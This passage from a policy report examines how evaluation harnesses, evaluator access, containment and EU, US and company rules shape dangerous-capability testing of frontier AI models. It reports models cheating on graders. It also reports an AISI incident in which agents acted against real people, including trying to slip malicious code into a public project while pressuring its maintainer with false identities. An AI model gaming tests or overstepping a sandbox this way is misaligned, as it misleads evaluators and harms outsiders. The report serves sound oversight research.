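A stronger harness could make the problem worse. The model has more chances to probe the grader if the harness lets it retry, gives it better tools or tells it how each submission scored. For example, a model might solve 30% of tasks honestly and cheat on 5% in a simple harness, then solve 32% honestly and cheat on 20% in a stronger one. Its raw score would rise from 35% to 52%, but only 2 of those 17 points would be an improvement in the ability the test is meant to measure. METR also believes that the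 harness's prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so a model's rate of cheating can differ between two harnesses that have the same tools.

Ideally, evaluators should fix the flaw in the task and run it again. If there isn't time, they should publish the result under all three treatments, as METR did. If all three results fall on the same side of the threshold, the choice of treatment doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive and the developer needs other evidence.

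METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement did little to support it, and some of the other evidence came from OpenAI itself.

### The access an evaluator needs

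For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and access to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide for setting up Codex and answered a questionnaire about risks. Testing a version without safeguards keeps evaluators from mistaking refusals for inability, and the guide helps outsiders run the developer's harness properly. Raw reasoning can show whether a model failed, gave up or cheated. It is less useful if training has taught the model to hide its intentions, so METR welcomed OpenAI's practice of not training against the reasoning.

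Outside evaluators often get less access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time, and proposes three levels. At the lowest level, evaluators can send the model requests and read its replies, with minimal information about how it works. The middle level adds substantial information and limited access to the model's internal signals. At the highest level, evaluators can fully examine the model's internals and retrain it.

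Evaluators can run the worked plan with little more than the lowest level of model access, provided that the developer removes the safeguards and shows them the model's reasoning. They would need the highest level of access to look for hidden abilities by fine-tuning, which recovered abilities that prompting missed in *The Elicitation Game*.

Time may be the harder constraint. AISI and Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. If every run used its full budget, the worked plan would require processing 105 billion tokens. Running nonstop, that is about 58,000 tokens per second over three weeks, or about 243,000 per second over five days. The developer would probably have to raise its usual limits on how fast a customer can send requests, and the evaluators would still need time to read the transcripts.

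Developers have reason to limit evaluators' access, because an evaluator might leak trade secrets or someone might steal a version of the model that will help with cyberattacks. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies in other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, records of who opened which files, and rooms where auditors can read documents but not remove them. These measures seem adequate for the access METR had, but they are less reassuring for full access to the internals of a very capable model, because the tools for giving such access without exposing secrets are still inefficient at that scale.

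Access also comes with conditions. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

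Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show how broad this control can be. One makes everything an unreleased model produces confidential and requires written approval before publication. Another exempts results from the version OpenAI has released to the public. An evaluator with similar terms could rerun its most important tests after the launch and publish the results without approval. This would be a useful check on the earlier report, but it could not cover the version without safeguards. OpenAI also offers to pay its assessors, but payment never depends on the result, and some decline it.

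### Keeping agents inside the test

An agent with realistic tools can act on the real world during a test. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes how this happened in an evaluation of seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations.

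Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

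No agent broke out of its isolated computer, because AISI had left the route to the internet open. Some instructions were also faulty and led the agent to believe it could not solve the task in the intended way. Faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, since agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to stay off real systems, and its technical report suggests that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that better wording might stop one particular deception, but that no wording will stop every misreading.

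The incident also threatened the validity of the test. One agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Those later attempts were no longer independent, so the usual error calculation would have understated the uncertainty in the results.

AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It stopped all the runs within about an hour, then paused its highest-risk hacking tests and promised three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens, and a review of how it designs its tests, including checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had made these changes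 and was able to resume most of its evaluations.

AISI now follows the principle that the test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), likewise warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, give the agent passwords and keys that expire quickly, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

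Containment makes a test less realistic, because a real attacker has the internet. Evaluators can recover much of the lost realism by copying the necessary software into the test network and building imitation websites there. If the agent still lacks something an attacker would have, evaluators should note this in the report, because the score may be too low. Running the test without containment would still be unwise. If agents in the worked plan went out of bounds as often as they did in AISI's evaluation, they would do so in about 128 of the 1,560 runs. A well-designed test should have a much lower rate, but even a few such runs would be unacceptable if evaluators discovered them only afterwards.

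### Objections to the procedure

The most practical objection is that developers won't wait. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that good evaluations are getting longer and more expensive while release cycles leave less time for them. Engineers' time is likely to be a bigger obstacle than computing. If an engineer costs $5,000 a week, four engineers working for three weeks cost $60,000, more than all the computing in the worked plan. Evaluators can save time by building and tuning the harnesses on an early version of the model, then running the scored tests on the final one. They still need those final runs because the model may improve a great deal in between, as Mythos Preview did.

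Cheap screening tests save less money than they seem to. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes research in which a benchmark called HELM kept nearly the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computing. A ranking can stay nearly the same with less testing because it depends on typical performance, but a capability threshold may depend on a few successes in very long runs, which a short test will miss. Evaluators can save money more safely by reserving the full plan for models that might be near a threshold and giving small updates a shorter test.

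A second worry is that evaluators who use the developer's harness depend on software the developer controls. The developer can change this software between the test and the release, and some of its features run on the developer's servers, where nobody else can inspect them. Evaluators can reduce the risk by recording the version they used, repeating a few tasks after the launch and always running their own harness as well. Leaving out the features that run on the developer's servers would make the test less realistic, because customers will use them without being able to inspect them either, and it wouldn't make the test more independent.

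It is less clear who should maintain the harnesses. If every evaluator builds its own, results are hard to compare. The Frontier Model Forum already reports this difficulty and attributes it to the lack of technical standards. If everyone shares one harness, a defect in it will affect every test. Dividing the work would reduce both problems. A public institute or a non-profit could maintain a simple standard harness with open code, release numbered versions, and rerun a few older models whenever it changes the harness. Each developer would maintain its own harness and a setup guide for outsiders. Evaluators would build the task-specific harnesses separately, so that they don't all make the same mistake, and keep the dangerous ones private.

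AISI would be a natural candidate to maintain the standard harness. It has already standardised its own elicitation experiments to make them easier to reproduce and compare, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it offers to help the industry develop shared practices. But it has no legal power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), and relies on the companies' goodwill. It might therefore hesitate to adopt a harness that an important developer disliked. Publishing the harness's code and the reasons for each change would help outsiders notice if that happened.

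## What laws, standards and company policies say about the harness

Most rules on testing AI models before release either don't mention harnesses or let the developer choose which to use. To compare the rules on a single case, suppose a developer tests a new model's hacking ability only in a minimal loop, with a command line, no compaction and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The model scores below the developer's threshold. The developer then sells it in a coding product that has compaction, subagents and no such cap.

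| Text | Whom it binds | When it applies | Does it mention harnesses? | Would the developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Before a model goes on the EU market, and after major changes | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Draft guide AI 800-2 from the US standards agency, NIST | Nobody | When an evaluator chooses to use it | Yes | Probably, if it reported the setup and limited its claims |
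| Guide from an international network of governments | Nobody | When an evaluator chooses to use it | Only to exclude their design | The guide doesn't cover this kind of test |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | By the time of release | No | Yes, unless its own policy promises more |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | From January 2027 | Apparently not | Probably, as in California |
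| White House accord of September 2026 | Six companies, voluntarily | Standards due by 31 January 2027 | Standards still to come | Not yet known |

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission describes as voluntary, sets out one way to meet these duties. A company that doesn't sign it must comply with the Act another way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the duties, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering a recall.

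Appendix 3.2 of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes on its website, requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art techniques" that minimise the risk of under-elicitation. Its examples include changing the scaffolding, tools and computing a model can use during the test. Signatories must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and must also match the way they expect people to use the model, "e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

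The developer in the example would fail the requirement on expected use, because a bare loop is not equivalent to a product with compaction and subagents. It couldn't excuse this by saying the product was unfinished at the time of the test, since the Code covers integrations that a company has only planned or considered. The Code also covers harnesses already in use with similar models, if the company knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model. The token cap would also be hard to defend, because Appendix 3.4 requires enough computing for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs", and AISI has shown that hacking results can keep improving up to 50 million tokens.

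A developer with no product of its own would be a harder case. It could cite Liu and Han's finding of hardly any difference between a minimal loop and Claude Code on software repairs. That finding would reasonably support a claim about software repairs, but only weakly support one about hacking. Appendix 3 doesn't specify a harness or token budget, so the EU's AI Office, which receives the companies' reports, would have to judge such arguments one by one.

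To help the AI Office judge, companies have to report how they elicited the model and what access and resources their testers had. They also have to supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five is very few for finding a fault in a harness. If the fault spoils 10% of attempts, the chance that none of the five samples shows it is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need some reason to suspect a problem.

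The Code also gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, and requires companies to give outside evaluators adequate time. AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, after the Act's duties had begun to apply. This suggests that practice fell some way short of what the Code describes, but it doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

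After release, the Code requires a company to update its report if something seriously undermines its reasons for thinking the model is safe. Examples include access to additional tools, more computing power and better evaluation methods. A much better harness could therefore require a new assessment, even if somebody else built it. If the company makes the change itself, it must finish the assessment before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, it must normally send an updated report at least every six months. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and later improvement, but does not specify its size.

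The Code lets a company skip outside testing for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. A harness that holds back the newer model can make the two look equal, which may have happened when OpenAI's hacking tests showed GPT-5 roughly level with o3. A weak harness would break the rules, since the Code's usual standards apply to these benchmarks, but the exemption removes the outside evaluator who would be most likely to notice.

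Industry guidance relies on similar comparisons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers may treat a new model as acceptable if it scores below a model they have already judged safe. It recommends prompting the models consistently and checking for refusals. Consistency alone would not have solved the problem with GPT-5, because OpenAI could have used the same harness for both models and still missed a difference that appeared in XBOW's harness.

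### American and international guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first public draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and covers both language models and agents. Comments closed on 31 March. The draft still appears to be the latest version, and the international network's guide cited it in July.

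The Box Commons, an organisation that wants independent certification of AI agents, reviewed NIST's draft guidance in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). According to the comment, the draft treats the harness as a test setting, along with limits on tokens, time and cost and a rule for stopping open-ended tasks. The draft also includes a practice on making "qualified claims". A developer could probably follow this guidance with a minimal loop if it described the loop and claimed only that the model had failed in that setup. The Box Commons criticises the draft for treating evaluation as a single event. It found no guidance on how often to repeat a test or what should trigger a new one, although harnesses change after release.

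In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. Its long section on elicitation says what evaluators "should" do but doesn't require it. Tests of agents are outside the guide's scope, though it says many of its practices apply to them too. It refers readers to other documents, including NIST's draft and METR's protocol, for the design of harnesses, and doesn't say whether a minimal loop is good enough.

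Some of the network's advice on prompts also applies to harnesses. The network says answers should always be scored the same way for every model, but it treats how an evaluator obtains those answers as a separate matter. An evaluator should hold the prompt fixed to learn whether it suits one model better than another, but adapt it to the model to learn what that model can do, because a prompt that works badly reveals little about the model's ability. OpenAI's playbook makes the same distinction for harnesses.

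The network's advice on dividing test items carries over less well to long agent tasks. It suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. For the 72 hacking tasks in the worked plan, that would leave about 18 for scoring instead of 60. The standard error of a 12% score could reach 7.7 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for 60 tasks, and evaluators could hardly distinguish a 12% success rate from one above the 20% threshold. The network warns that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items usually matters more. Because long agent tasks are expensive to write, evaluators should probably reverse the proportions for them.

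NIST is also preparing guidance on evaluating uplift, which is how much a model helps a person. It is accepting comments on a first draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) Uplift studies matter here because a skilled person can give a model hints that no automatic harness would, as the ARTEMIS experiment showed.

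### Federal testing, the accord and state laws

The US government tests frontier models through CAISSI, a centre at NIST formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its work includes assessing models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology and testing how well agents resist attack (NIST slides, 2026). In 2026 it evaluated open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai and took part in a joint exercise with AISI, according to its NIST news page.

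Federal testing before release is voluntary for American developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in August that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. A developer that tested only in a minimal loop would break no federal rule. If it gave the centre access, government testers could build a better harness and find what the developer had missed.

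The White House accord of September 2026 adds commitments for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose their auditors before the standards exist. An auditor could check that a company ran the tests it had promised without assessing the quality of the harness. The accord will therefore affect the choice of harness only if the January standards cover the quality of tests as well as the procedures around them.

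California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) is legally binding. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and of outside evaluators' role.

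SB 53 does not address elicitation, tools or harnesses, so the developer in the example could comply by publishing an accurate summary of its weak test. But the law requires a large developer to follow its published framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer had promised in its framework to test with the best available harness, it could break the law by relying on the weak test.

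The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was more demanding than California's SB 53. It required a developer's test procedure to consider whether someone could make the model more dangerous by running it with more computing power or combining it with other software. That would cover harnesses and token budgets, so testing a model only in a minimal loop with a low token cap would have been hard to justify. The amendments agreed when the governor signed the act in December 2025 brought it close to SB 53, and the amended act seems to require no more than SB 53 does for harnesses.

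The European and Californian thresholds both count the operations used in training, so a better harness or longer agent runs don't affect whether a model meets them. A company that trains more efficiently could produce a very capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and SB 53 would not treat it as a frontier model however well it performed as an agent.

### What the companies promise

Because SB 53 enforces a developer's own promises, the exact wording of company policies matters. The table compares the 2025 editions of three such policies.

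| | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April) | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May) | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The best available at the time | What a realistic attacker could use | One that suits the systems people are likely to build |
| Token budget | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Later improvement | Treats each result as a lower bound and reassesses when methods improve | Forecasts improvement before the next full round of tests | Sets alert levels meant to give warning before a threshold |
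| Internal use | Covers internal agents that substantially advance the frontier | Ties full tests to growth in capability, not to release | Extends safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses |

Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic issued a third version of its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI changed its review process in November. The table therefore shows how the three companies approached the problem, but not necessarily their current rules.

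OpenAI made the strongest promise about the harness, and the developer in the example would clearly break it. Under Anthropic's wording, whether the developer complied would depend on the attacker the test is meant to represent. A minimal loop might be enough to represent an amateur who types requests into a simple tool, but not a group that can build its own harness. Google DeepMind's wording would probably require something like the developer's coding product, which the developer already knows people will use.

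California's SB 53 makes companies' safety policies enforceable, which could lead companies to write vaguer ones. A company that promises the best available harness risks a penalty if it falls short, while one that promises "appropriate" testing risks much less. The penalty is small for a large AI company, but a finding that it broke its own safety policy would be embarrassing.

The reports that accompany new models show how companies apply their policies. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) states that the company tried several elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It describes the results as a lower bound that longer runs, fine-tuning or other harnesses might exceed. OpenAI decides where scaffolding and prompting are relevant. The general statement doesn't specify a harness or a budget, so readers have to look for those in the descriptions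 of individual tests.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' published practice with Appendix 3.2 of the European Code. It recorded that Anthropic had adjusted the amount of computing in its hacking tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example through flexible token limits. In some tests on biological and other weapons, Anthropic reported whether the model succeeded at least once in five attempts. Both facts concern the computing budget, and neither shows whether the model had good tools or could keep its earlier reasoning. A company can therefore do well on computing and still test in a poor harness.

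### Testing before internal use

Developers often use a new model internally before they sell it. Their staff may run it with fewer restrictions, larger budgets and access to the company's own code, in a harness that outsiders don't have. The model could therefore speed up AI research, or act against its developer's wishes, before release. A test done only at public launch would come too late to prevent this.

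The European Code covers this period, but less strictly. A company may continue developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The full assessment, which must follow the elicitation rules in Appendix 3, is not due until the model goes on the market. Before then, the company must run lighter tests at points it chooses, and these need not meet Appendix 3. The developer in the example could use its minimal loop for the lighter tests, give the model to its staff for several months, and still comply if it had reasonable grounds to think the risk acceptable.

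SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it reviews its assessments before deciding to use a frontier model extensively inside the company. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also leaves the testing method to the developer here.

OpenAI announced a more direct rule in November 2026. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The timing is right, but to make the review informative, testers would need to run the model in the harness that staff will use, since a public version of Codex might have fewer tools and a smaller budget.

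Requiring a full test before any employee can try a model would be impractical, because developers produce many intermediate versions and the staff who build the harness need to experiment with them. A workable rule could let a small team use the model in a contained environment, but require the full test before the company gives it to hundreds of employees or lets it act on internal systems. The Code already lists user access and computing among the possible triggers for its lighter tests, and rule-makers could use the same triggers for the full test.

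### Naming a harness, requiring the best one, or requiring disclosure

A rule that names a particular harness is the easiest to enforce. An inspector only has to check which software the developer ran, and every model gets the same treatment. But harnesses change much faster than rules. The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter suggested reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years. If a rule had limited tests to 50 turns, as Irregular did with GPT-5, developers could have kept complying long after such tests had stopped showing what their models could do.

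A harness named in a law, standard or policy can suit one model and not another. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, seemed to do much worse in Codex than in METR's harness. Developers would also know the harness in advance, so they could train their models to do well or badly in it.

Requiring the best available harness avoids these problems, because the standard rises as harnesses improve. But nobody can show that no better harness exists, so a developer can never be sure that it has complied. To prove a breach, a regulator would have to build a better harness, repeat the test and show that the developer could have done the same at the time. The developer could reply that the improvement was unknown then, or too expensive. The European Code's requirement of "state-of-the-art" elicitation has this weakness, though its rule on expected use is much easier to check.

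A regulator could make the requirement more practical by judging the evaluators' effort instead of their result. METR suggested in 2024 that a second team should try to improve on the evaluators' score. If a competent team with two weeks and a fixed budget can't raise the score much, the first team has probably done enough. A large improvement would show that it hadn't, without any argument about which harness was best. This would take more staff time than checking a list of settings, so it makes most sense for models close to a threshold.

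Disclosure is the least burdensome of the three options. A developer has to publish the harness, the budget and the scoring rule so that others can judge the test. This also discourages careless use of weak setups, because competitors and researchers will point them out. But readers who know that a harness lacked a feature still can't tell what the score would have been with it. For example, nobody could have worked out from a description of the Standard harness how much GPT-6 Astra would gain from its adapter on ARC-AGI-3. Disclosure alone also doesn't prevent a release, and publishing the code of an effective attack harness would be dangerous.

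A combined rule could set a minimum by function, without naming any product:

- The developer gives the model at least the tools, memory and computing budget that its customers or staff will have.
- It reports how much the score rose over the last doubling of the budget.
- It lets an outside evaluator repeat the most important tests in a different harness.

The European Code already contains something close to the first and requires outside evaluation in most cases, but it doesn't require scores at different budgets. Adding that requirement would help, because a regulator can see from a single graph of those scores whether the test stopped too early.

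The developer in the example would fail the combined rule because its customers have compaction and it tested the model without it. An inspector could confirm this by comparing the features of the test harness with those of the customers' harness. The rule would work less well for a company that publishes its model's weights and has no product, since it would have no customer harness to match. For such a company, a rule-maker would have to base the requirement on the resources of a plausible attacker, which are much harder to agree on.
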